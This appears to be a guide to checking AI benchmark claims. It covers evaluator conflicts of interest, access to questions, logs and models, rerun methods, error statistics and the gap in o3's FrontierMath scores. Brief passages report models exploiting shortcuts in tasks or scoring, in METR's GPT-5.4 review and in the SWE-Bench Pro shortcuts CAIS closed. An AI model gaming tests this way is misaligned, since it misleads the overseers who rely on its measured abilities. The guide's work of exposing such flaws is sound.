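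Evaluators differ on which donations they accept. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce took nothing from the companies themselves, had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026, and accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control.

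The 38% is still a large share to receive from people whose wealth may depend on the companies under evaluation. It may also understate the connection, since Transluce counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they donated. The figure would therefore leave out a former employee who still held a large stake. Outsiders can debate this only because Transluce published the breakdown of its funding.

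METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies and has taken no funding from the companies. But it uses a significant amount of free model access from them, both for evaluations and for its general research. Losing that access would hurt its work, so METR still depends on the companies to some extent, even though it has reduced its financial tie to them.

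### What the critics of AEF-1 have found

The most detailed criticism comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026) maps the donors and former employers that connect the forum's members to AI companies. People involved with the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a list of loopholes in December.

#### Recent jobs and job offers

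AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no. So can someone with a job offer from it. Scientific journals commonly look further back. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

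Some evaluators have had personal ties to the companies whose models they evaluated. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his former job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI before he co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. One evaluator in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.

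These cases show a fault in the checklist, which anyone can confirm by reading it. But Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a finding in the evaluations that was wrong or softer than the evidence warranted, so the cases don't establish a fault there. To look for such a finding, a checker could compare how the METR report treats OpenAI with how it treats other companies on similar evidence, and ask which parts Cunningham worked on.

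The job talks deserve more weight than the other two cases because readers can't check much of the key evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, so a possible motive for bias matters. The same job talks would hardly matter if METR had been counting correct answers to public multiple-choice questions, because readers could check the count.

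In METR's defense, it disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. The promise seems to have worked here, although a reader who looked only at the AEF-1 checklist would have missed the conflict.

#### Competitors and donors

AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the assessor, but Bak-Coleman finds no express bar on control by that company's competitors. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an outside assessor in November 2026. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. So far, the investment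 is only a reason to check for unduly harsh findings about OpenAI.

He also objects that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His November post describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that individual intentions don't matter, because the public has to be able to see the evaluators as independent.

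Who funds an evaluator can fairly affect its legitimacy, but it reveals less about accuracy, partly because donors' motives do not all favor the same result. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that evaluators have also come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. A donor with shares in Anthropic might like a reassuring report, while one who fears human extinction might find an alarming report more persuasive, and the same donor could have both motives. A reader therefore can't tell from the donors' identities whether a given risk estimate is too high or too low.

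Social ties raise a similar problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the independence rules for accountants. The broader test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The job talks, at least, would have that effect on many reasonable outsiders.

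#### The need to be invited back

Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is the hardest for any standard to address. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for future access has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the company pays nothing and makes no threats. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic supplied access to the model and much of the information, and could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

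There is some evidence against the worry. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the AI research and development section of an Anthropic risk report. The review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the analysis of a staff survey in particular. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). So METR was willing to publish an unwelcome finding, and Anthropic did not cut off its access afterwards. This is only one company and one evaluator, though, and readers can't tell from a published criticism what the evaluator decided to leave out.

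In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. The forum says its list of conditions is not comprehensive.

Other proposals would stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. They also want assessors to rotate between companies, as auditors of listed British companies must. They cite as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and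 ignored signs of fraud. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a central body that would both fund and accredit evaluators. Either plan would weaken evaluators' incentive to please a particular company, if the companies agreed in advance to give access to whichever evaluator they were sent.

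## Getting access to questions, code, models and run logs

Once a checker has written down the claim and who controlled the test, it helps to choose a check and ask only for the material it requires, since different checks need different material. A company will also find a narrow request harder to refuse than a demand for everything.

| Material | Checks it permits | What a checker can't establish without it |
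|---|---|---|
| The published report only | Testing whether the claim is specific; calculating bounds; comparing with other published scores | What exactly the company claimed |
| A public sample of items | Auditing the sample; writing similar new items | Whether the tasks match the benchmark's description |
| All items and reference answers | A full item audit; searching the web for earlier copies | How many items are faulty |
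| Grader code | Feeding in answers already known to be right or wrong | Whether the grader marks answers correctly |
| Run logs | Reanalysis; finding dropped runs, time-outs and shortcuts | Whether the published number follows from the runs |
| The exact model version, scaffold and settings | Reproduction, if the checker also has the items and grader | Whether the score comes back |
| Training data | Searching directly for the items | Whether the developer trained the model on them |

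Reproduction requires the most access, because the checker needs the items, the grader, the scaffold and the right model. For reanalysis, the checker may need only the logs. Replication with new items requires only the model and a good description of the tasks, so while the model is on sale, a sponsor can't prevent it by keeping everything else secret.

A missing piece can also limit what a successful check proves. Suppose a university group has all 100 questions of a test but no logs, and finds that eight reference answers are wrong. The group has shown that the test is faulty, but it can't calculate the effect on the company's score without knowing what the model answered on those eight questions. The corrected score could be up to eight points higher or lower.

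### How much companies and evaluators publish

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how often published results come with the settings needed to rerun them. They collected 101,955 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from common testing software, public leaderboards and direct contributions. Their program matched the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark, then checked each result for a minimal reproducibility record.

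For an ordinary test, that record has fields only for the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may produce. Tests in which a model acts over many steps need two more fields, for the evaluation plan and its limits. A result can pass without a random seed or a hardware description.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, 4,975 of 5,079 results (98%) lacked at least one of the required fields about how the test was run. The benchmark itself was well documented, with 26 of 28 descriptive fields filled in.

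The wider collection had similar gaps, with at least one field missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. No result on a multi-step test included the plan or the limits. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers filled in none.

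These figures probably overstate somewhat how much developers withhold. The collection is incomplete, and a developer may have given the temperature in a technical report that nobody copied into the database. A checker should look at the original report before reporting that a setting is missing.

Reuel and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to one organisation and 61.8% according to another. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. Most scores can't be compared across organisations, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs.

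Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence that a test is good, when the score measures only documentation. Publishing a test's settings would also do little to help outsiders who can't obtain the test itself. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticizes AI companies for reporting results from internal tests that are unavailable to outsiders.

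A checker can find a fuller list of details to request in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). It recommends that outside evaluators report most of the details that a refutable claim needs, along with the running time, the cost, and how they looked for faulty tasks and prior exposure. OpenAI makes this subject to security and confidentiality, and it asks for descriptions of the tasks, not the tasks themselves. Still, a checker can reasonably ask OpenAI to meet the standard it recommends to others.

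### Public questions and secret ones

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to inspect items by hand where possible. It also notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that models see them in training. Both practices are good, but outsiders can't inspect what the sponsor keeps private. There are several compromises, all of which require readers to take some claims on trust.

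The simplest way to give partial access is to publish a sample of the questions with their logs. This works well for estimating how many questions are faulty, provided that the sample is random. If experts find no faults in 50 randomly chosen questions, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 6% of the whole set is faulty. The calculation is invalid if the sponsor chose the 50 questions, because the sponsor could have picked the ones it had checked most carefully. Published questions also can no longer serve as a secret test.

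A private held-out set protects against contamination better than a public one, but readers can't inspect its questions. The protection also depends on who can see them. As the FrontierMath case showed, a sponsor may have access to a set that rival developers can't see. The questions also become less secure each time a company's servers receive them during a test.

A trusted third party can hold the test items and run every model itself, as NIST does with its sequestered data. The reader then has to trust the tester instead of the sponsor, which is an improvement if the tester has no stake in the result. Developers may still refuse to give the tester deeper access because they want to protect trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running tests that need this access on confidential-computing hardware, which protects data while it is being processed, and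 limiting what information can leave. Similar hardware could in principle hide test questions from the developer. The technology is still awkward to use, partly because some systems need every party to be online at the same time.

#### Committing to the questions in advance

The last compromise uses cryptography to show that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results. Before the test, the sponsor runs each question and its answer through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprints. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. When the sponsor later reveals a question and its answer, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches.

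A short or predictable file needs extra protection. If the file contained only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, an outsider could compute the fingerprints of A, B, C and D and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to each file before hashing it prevents this.

Fingerprinting each item separately also prevents the sponsor from hand-picking the sample. The sponsor publishes 500 fingerprints, an outsider draws 50 numbers at random, and the sponsor must reveal those 50 items. It can't swap in better ones, and the other 450 stay secret.

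A commitment doesn't show that the questions are sound or that the sponsor kept them from its training team. A sponsor could also commit to ten tests and announce only the one on which its model did best, unless it had to state in advance which test it would report.

### A vendor that disclosed its own conflicts

*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) describes the Iterate Business Intelligence Benchmark (IB² or IBIB), which combines several of these methods. All three authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. The benchmark has 128 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, charts, software tools and databases. They tested eleven systems from other companies, some of which compete with Iterate, and kept the tasks secret.

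The authors are unusually frank about their conflicts of interest. Iterate funded the study and paid the full $245.99 for running the models, and no vendor provided credits or early access. The authors tested no Iterate product. They did not consult the vendors about the test or give them a chance to reply before publication. They acknowledge that they had already used up the questions held in reserve, and that an Iterate employee controlled the decision to use them.

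These disclosures let a reader identify the problems precisely, but several of the problems remain.

Iterate originally built the benchmark to decide when its own products were ready for release. Leaving those products out of the ranking removes the most obvious way to favour them. But the tasks may still reward whatever Iterate's engineers cared about, and the authors accept that excluding the products doesn't fix this.

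Using up the reserve also weakens the paper's own finding that four of the seven groups of tasks no longer separated the best systems. Unseen questions could have confirmed this, but none were left.

The paper concedes that a private set of questions is "unfalsifiable by the reader". It promises worked examples, but these are synthetic illustrations, not a random sample of the real test. The whole set is also fingerprinted, so that any unrecorded change between runs would show up. Since there is no plan to publish the questions, most readers will never be able to check the fingerprint against them. The paper still lists independent review of the reference answers as a requirement for a later version.

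Run logs can show why a system scored poorly. A system built from two GLM models, made by the Chinese developer Z.AI, scored 41.10 overall but only 5 out of 100 on the tool-use tasks. The test requires answers in JSON, a strict data format, with no other text. On 17 of the 18 tool-use tasks, the system produced valid JSON but wrapped it in ordinary sentences, and the grader marked these answers as failures. The authors admit that a more lenient program would recover most of them.

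The overall score is the average of seven groups, so perfect marks on the tool-use tasks would add (100 − 5)/7, or about 14 points. The real gain might be much smaller, because the answers inside the wrapping could be wrong. The authors did not rescore them because their rules forbid revisiting the scoring after seeing the results, which is a sensible rule for a company with a commercial interest. An outsider with the logs could calculate the score both ways, but the authors released no raw outputs.

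Others can criticize and reuse the procedure itself. The paper suggests that the next step is to apply it to someone else's public questions, which would remove both the secrecy and the fit to Iterate's products.

### Practical and legal barriers

A checker who has every question and a perfect grader may still be unable to test the original model, because companies often replace their models. Rerunning the benchmark on a successor doesn't test the original claim. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent replication needs stable access to the same model after newer versions have replaced it. The o3 model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 is difficult to check because customers later received a different version. A checker can keep a copy of an open model, since anyone can download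 its weights.

Contracts create another barrier. Stenstrom and colleagues reviewed the public terms of every provider they used and found one that expressly prohibited benchmarking, but they withheld its name. The same open model scored 26 on one host, 62 on a second and 68 on the unnamed one. The first accepted only four images per request when the test needed thirteen, and the second cut off long answers. Nobody else can reproduce the 68 without knowing which host it came from.

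For the other named providers, the authors found no explicit ban on publishing aggregate comparisons. They add that a private contract can override the public terms, so a checker with a corporate account should read that contract first.

A company can also close a checker's account. *Safeguarding third party AI research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that the companies being studied control the accounts researchers need, and that many block certain requests. Speakers at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) called for safe harbours, meaning legal and technical protections for outside evaluators. People who deliberately try to make a model misbehave need these most. Someone running a mathematics test is less likely to break the rules, but can still lose access. It is therefore wise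 to save every output during the run and to get any promise of continued access in writing.

The cost of running a test varies widely. The cheapest complete run of IB² cost $2.43. At the high end, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A checker who can afford only the smaller budget can't refute a score obtained with the larger one. Paying experts to audit difficult questions adds to the cost.

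New laws will make some access compulsory. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries of them. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have already committed to giving qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. Both are mainly about safety, so they probably won't help someone who doubts a coding score in a launch announcement. Another limitation of the Illinois law is that the company being audited commissions the audit.

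### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from use of an ordinary customer account to inspection of the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and they define three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. The last column below applies these levels to benchmark scores.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Use in checking a benchmark score |
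|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs | Minimal, such as the system prompt and brief assurances about internal tests | Rerunning the test or trying new questions |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probability of each token, and training on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, including test methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Checking the reported uncertainty; better statistical tests for prior exposure |
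| AL3 | Full access to internal states | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports and controlled searches of the training data | Comparing the claim with the company's own records; searching for the questions |

Someone checking a published score usually needs only AL1 access to the model, but the most useful information, the company's full internal test reports, comes only with AL3. A company could reasonably provide AL1 model access together with those reports. Charnock and colleagues worry that detailed test records could reveal hazardous information, for example about pathogens, and suggest redacting it. Records of a model answering school-level mathematics questions pose no such danger, though they might still reveal something about how the company builds its scaffold.

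Time is often the tightest limit. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Companies have recently promised much deeper access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to embed evaluators and give them the same access as employees. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

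### Why access is not evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies make too little use of non-public information, and proposes four levels of assurance based on deeper access. But an evaluator can have full access and still establish nothing about a particular claim, an objection summarized in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

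Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, so even an evaluator with full access would have to rely on judgement.

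Benchmark scores are easier to check. Someone with the right records can refute a claim such as "The model solved 71% of these 500 problems under these settings." Cotra's objection still applies to the vague version of such a claim in a press release.

The evaluator also has to examine what the company provides. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers read the runs and found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. An outside report should therefore state which records the evaluators received, how many they read and what they looked for.

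## Re-running the test and explaining a different score

A checker who has the questions, the grader and the model can run the test again. The new score will rarely match the published one exactly, so the checker has to work out whether chance could explain the gap and, if not, what caused it.

### Setting up a re-run

It helps to record the full setup before running anything: the model's dated name, the benchmark release, the exact scaffold and grader code, the host, and the time and token limits. Hardware can matter too when a model has to write and run software. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, in which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks, lists 8 processors and 16 GB of memory for each task and a time limit of 100 minutes.

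The next step is to reproduce a score that is already well established. If the setup can't do that, it may be broken, so a low score for the disputed model means very little.

CAIS wanted to compare all models using the same scaffold, Terminus-2, which gives a model a command line as its only tool. To validate its setup, it also ran three OpenAI models with Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, and compared the results with OpenAI's reported scores.

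| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

With Codex, CAIS's scores were within 4 points of OpenAI's on all three models, so CAIS's software was probably not badly broken. Where the scores differed, OpenAI's were higher. One possible reason is that CAIS had closed two shortcuts, which let a model find the real fix in a project's history or download it from GitHub. If OpenAI left them open, its models could have scored a little higher.

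The GPT-5.4 mini results also show why it helps to change one thing at a time. With Terminus-2, the model scored 16.1 points below OpenAI's figure. Switching only the scaffold recovered 12.4 of those points, leaving 3.7 unexplained. If CAIS had also switched the host and the time limit, it couldn't have told which change mattered. But the combined effect of several changes isn't always the sum of their separate effects. A longer time limit may help a better scaffold but not a simple one, so the checker should also try the most important changes together.

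The log needs a separate entry for every attempt that ends without an answer, because a crash and a wrong answer look the same in the total score. When Epoch AI tested a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath soon after its release, 21 of the 290 problems still had no answer after at least ten retries. Epoch AI marked them wrong and published a score of 10%. The model would have scored about 17% if it had solved all 21. These failures did not recur in a later run.

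Dropping the failures can be even more misleading. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort answered 37 of 100 visual puzzles and got 82% of those right. But its earlier answers were more accurate than its later ones, and weaker settings tended to fail on the puzzles it left unanswered. The score over all 100 puzzles would be about 30% if the missing answers counted as wrong and about 93% if they counted as right. ARC Prize sensibly kept the result off its leaderboard.

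Epoch AI handled an unreliable host better when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2. It chose 100 FrontierMath problems at random and retried each one until the run finished. A score on 100 problems is less precise than one on 290, but a random sample doesn't favour the easy ones.

One run is also not enough if the model's answers vary from run to run. Evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question science test, between 8 and 32 times and average the scores.

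### Common causes of a gap

Epoch AI measured or collected most of the effects below in its study of why benchmark scores differ. CAIS measured how the scaffold affects SWE-Bench Pro scores, and OpenAI (2025) reported the effect of context length (how much text a model can handle at once) when it released o3 and o4-mini.

| What differed | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | 74% to 80% for one open model on GPQA-Diamond, possibly all chance |
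| Scaffold | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified; 4% to 25% for GPT models on SWE-Bench Pro |
| Programming interface | Up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI; 23 points on tau-bench, according to MiniMax |
| Context length | About 3% for o4-mini and under 1% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified |
| Omitted tasks | 477 of 500 run; could lower a 70% score by at most 3.2 points |

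Changing the scaffold can reverse a ranking. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.4 appears to lead by about 4 points. When CAIS ran both models with the Terminus-2 scaffold, Claude led by about 6 points (56.7% to 50.5%). A shared scaffold prevents each company from tuning its own, but it may still suit some models better than others. Epoch AI advises using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to measure how much a model can do. Reproducing a company's score requires that company's scaffold, regardless of which scaffold is fairer.

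The host that runs the model can affect the score as much as any choice the evaluator makes. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same, and found that every model's score varied by host. The causes included refused requests and cut-off answers. For example, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to do the test properly, and several hosts didn't allow that many.

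Epoch AI deliberately counted these errors as wrong answers, which it avoids doing in its regular results, so a careful evaluator should see smaller differences. But hosts served a new model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than an established one, Qwen3. Outside evaluators are therefore most likely to get a misleadingly low score in the first days after a release, when readers most want a second opinion.

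In some tests, the score also depends on a second model, such as the one that plays the customer in tau-bench. OpenAI ran some of its tests with GPT-4.1 in this role because it follows instructions much better than the older GPT-4o. An outsider who kept GPT-4o might get a lower score for o3 because the simulated customer didn't follow its instructions. OpenAI also warned that outsiders may not be able to reproduce its web-browsing scores exactly, because ChatGPT and the API use different search engines.

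### How much of a gap is chance

A score on a limited number of questions is an estimate, and its standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or 3.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, either side of the score, from 71% to 83%.

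Scores of 74% and 80% both fall inside that interval, so they don't necessarily conflict. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 4.2 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 6 points or more about 15% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error with every score. It also warns that the simple formula for the standard error is wrong for tests that give partial credit, where it should be calculated from the measured spread of the marks.

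#### Variation between questions and between runs

The ±6 points combine two kinds of chance. The model might have done better or worse on a different set of 198 questions, and it might also answer the same questions differently in another run. Only the second kind matters when a checker reruns the same test.

Suppose a test has 200 questions. The model always gets 124 right, always gets 16 wrong and has an even chance on the other 60. Its expected score is 154 out of 200, or 77%. The ordinary formula again gives a standard error of 3.0 points, but only the 60 uncertain questions can change between runs. They contribute √(60 × 0.25)/200, or 1.9 points. The rest of the error, 2.3 points, comes from the choice of questions. (The two parts combine as squares: 1.9² + 2.3² is about 3.0².)

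Averaging eight runs would reduce the first part from 1.9 points to 0.7 but leave the second at 2.3. Running the test a thousand times would show very precisely how the model does on those 200 questions, but hardly anything more about how it would do on others.

Epoch AI's 74% and 80% were the lowest and highest of its averages across several settings. For the imaginary model in this example, a 6-point gap between two runs picked in advance would be fairly surprising, but the best and worst of eight runs would typically be about 5.5 points apart. Epoch AI also saw a similar spread when it repeated the test without changing the setup, which is more direct evidence.

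The same distinction affects Epoch AI's reassuring comparison of developers' GPQA-Diamond scores with its own. Epoch AI tested one model from each of eight developers, and every reported score was within one standard error of Epoch AI's result. The standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, about what the ordinary formula gives, so they include the variation between questions. But both sides used the same questions, so much of that variation should cancel when the scores are compared, and one standard error was too wide a margin.

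The gaps are still small. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and on average they were 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Any exaggeration on this benchmark was therefore slight, although the test could easily have missed an exaggeration of 2 or 3 points.

#### Paired comparisons

Comparing two models (or two runs) question by question removes much of the noise without adding questions. Suppose model A gets 154 of 200 questions right (77%) and model B gets 142 (71%). A checker who has only these totals would calculate a standard error of 4.4 points for the 6-point difference. The difference is then 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence that A is better.

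Now suppose the logs show that both models got the same 136 questions right and the same 40 wrong. A alone solved 18 questions, and B alone solved 6. The 176 questions on which they agree reveal nothing about which model is better. The checker gives each question +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did and 0 otherwise, and takes the standard error of the average of those numbers:

SE = √(variance of the differences / n) = √(0.117/200) = 2.4 points

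The same 6-point gap is now 2.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the general version of this formula. It is more precise than the unpaired formula whenever the two models tend to succeed on the same questions, as most do because some questions are harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends pairing, since a sharper analysis takes far fewer resources than a better model or more computing. Pairing requires question-by-question results for both models, which is another reason to ask a company for its logs.

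Related questions need a different correction. If a reading test has ten questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may get all ten wrong, so the ten answers aren't independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* computed standard errors for Anthropic models on two popular tests and found that accounting for related questions could make them more than three times as large. A threefold increase is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions.

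### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10% for o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, according to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath score of around 10% for the released model. OpenAI had announced a score of 25.2% the previous December.

Chance can't explain the 15-point difference between the two scores. If OpenAI used all 180 problems in the December version, its score has a standard error of 3.2 points. Epoch AI's score on 290 problems has a standard error of 1.8 points. The difference then has a standard error of 3.7 points, so 15 points is about four standard errors.

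Epoch AI suggested that the gap might come from a more powerful internal scaffold, more computing per problem, or the different set of problems. Another possible reason, based on ARC Prize's account, is that the model OpenAI released was different from the one it had announced.

#### The different problems

The change from 180 to 290 problems is the easiest explanation to test with arithmetic. OpenAI's score corresponds to about 45 right answers out of 180. Suppose Epoch AI ran the same model in the same way, and the larger set kept all the old problems. Even if the model failed every new problem, it would still score about 15.5% (45 out of 290).

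Epoch AI had taken ten problems out of the full set of 300 to publish as examples. If o3 had solved all ten in December, the minimum would fall to 35 out of 290, or 12%. That is near 10%, but o3 would also have to fail every new problem to score that low. A harder set could explain part of the gap, but almost certainly not all of it.

#### The different model

This explanation is the best documented. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the o3-preview that ARC Prize had tested in December. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI had also tuned the released model for chat and product use. BusinessGhana reported that Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said at the release that the production version was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and might show benchmark "disparities".

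ARC Prize could measure the change on its own puzzles. In December o3-preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted. In April the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, on the same semi-private set. (It failed to answer seven puzzles at medium effort, so its score there could have been as high as 60%.)

The size of that drop can't be applied directly to FrontierMath. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in o3-preview's training, and that it had not directly trained the released model on those puzzles. Some of the drop may therefore reflect this difference in training rather than lower ability. The puzzles also have little to do with research mathematics. ARC Prize's results are strong evidence that the two models performed differently, but only weak evidence of how much that difference lowered the FrontierMath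 score.

#### The larger budget

The "aggressive" settings in OpenAI's announcement already suggested a larger computing budget. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the released model did not offer the level of computing it had used for o3-preview, so customers could not have paid to recreate the December conditions.

There is good evidence that o3-preview benefited from more compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the model's score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI also wrote that the released o3's performance kept improving when it had longer to think.

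The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap on FrontierMath, where OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI got 11%. Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer had the reasoning records from OpenAI's high-scoring run. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, he said that OpenAI had given the model drastically longer to reason than customers could give it, and that the model often used the time to catch and correct its mistakes. Glazer was "pretty sure" that no public setting could reach that level. This is the most direct evidence available because someone outside OpenAI had read the records, though they were for o3-mini, not o3.

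The unexplained darker bar in OpenAI's December chart also fits this explanation, since chance could explain the difference between its 7% and Epoch AI's 10%. The bar may show the result of an ordinary single attempt, though this is a guess. If so, OpenAI published a fair forecast of what customers would get and then drew attention to the larger number.

#### The scaffold

OpenAI has not described the software it used for the 25.2%, so there is little direct evidence about its effect on the score. A Python tool alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Epoch AI's setup also lets models run Python. But OpenAI's tools may have been better in other ways. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold raised o3-mini's score by 22 points, according to OpenAI's figures.

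#### A higher score for the same released model

The released model later scored higher than Epoch AI's 10%. Epoch AI's *o3*, a page of current results, lists it at 33% on what appears to be the corrected version of FrontierMath's main problem set. Epoch AI had raised the token budget tenfold since April 2025 and, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, corrected 123 faulty problems.

The effects of those two changes can't be fully separated. Suppose o3 got none of the faulty problems right before the corrections and a third of them afterwards. The corrections would then account for about 14 of the 23 extra points, and the larger budget could account for the other 9. If o3 had already solved some of the faulty problems, the larger budget would have to account for more of the gain.

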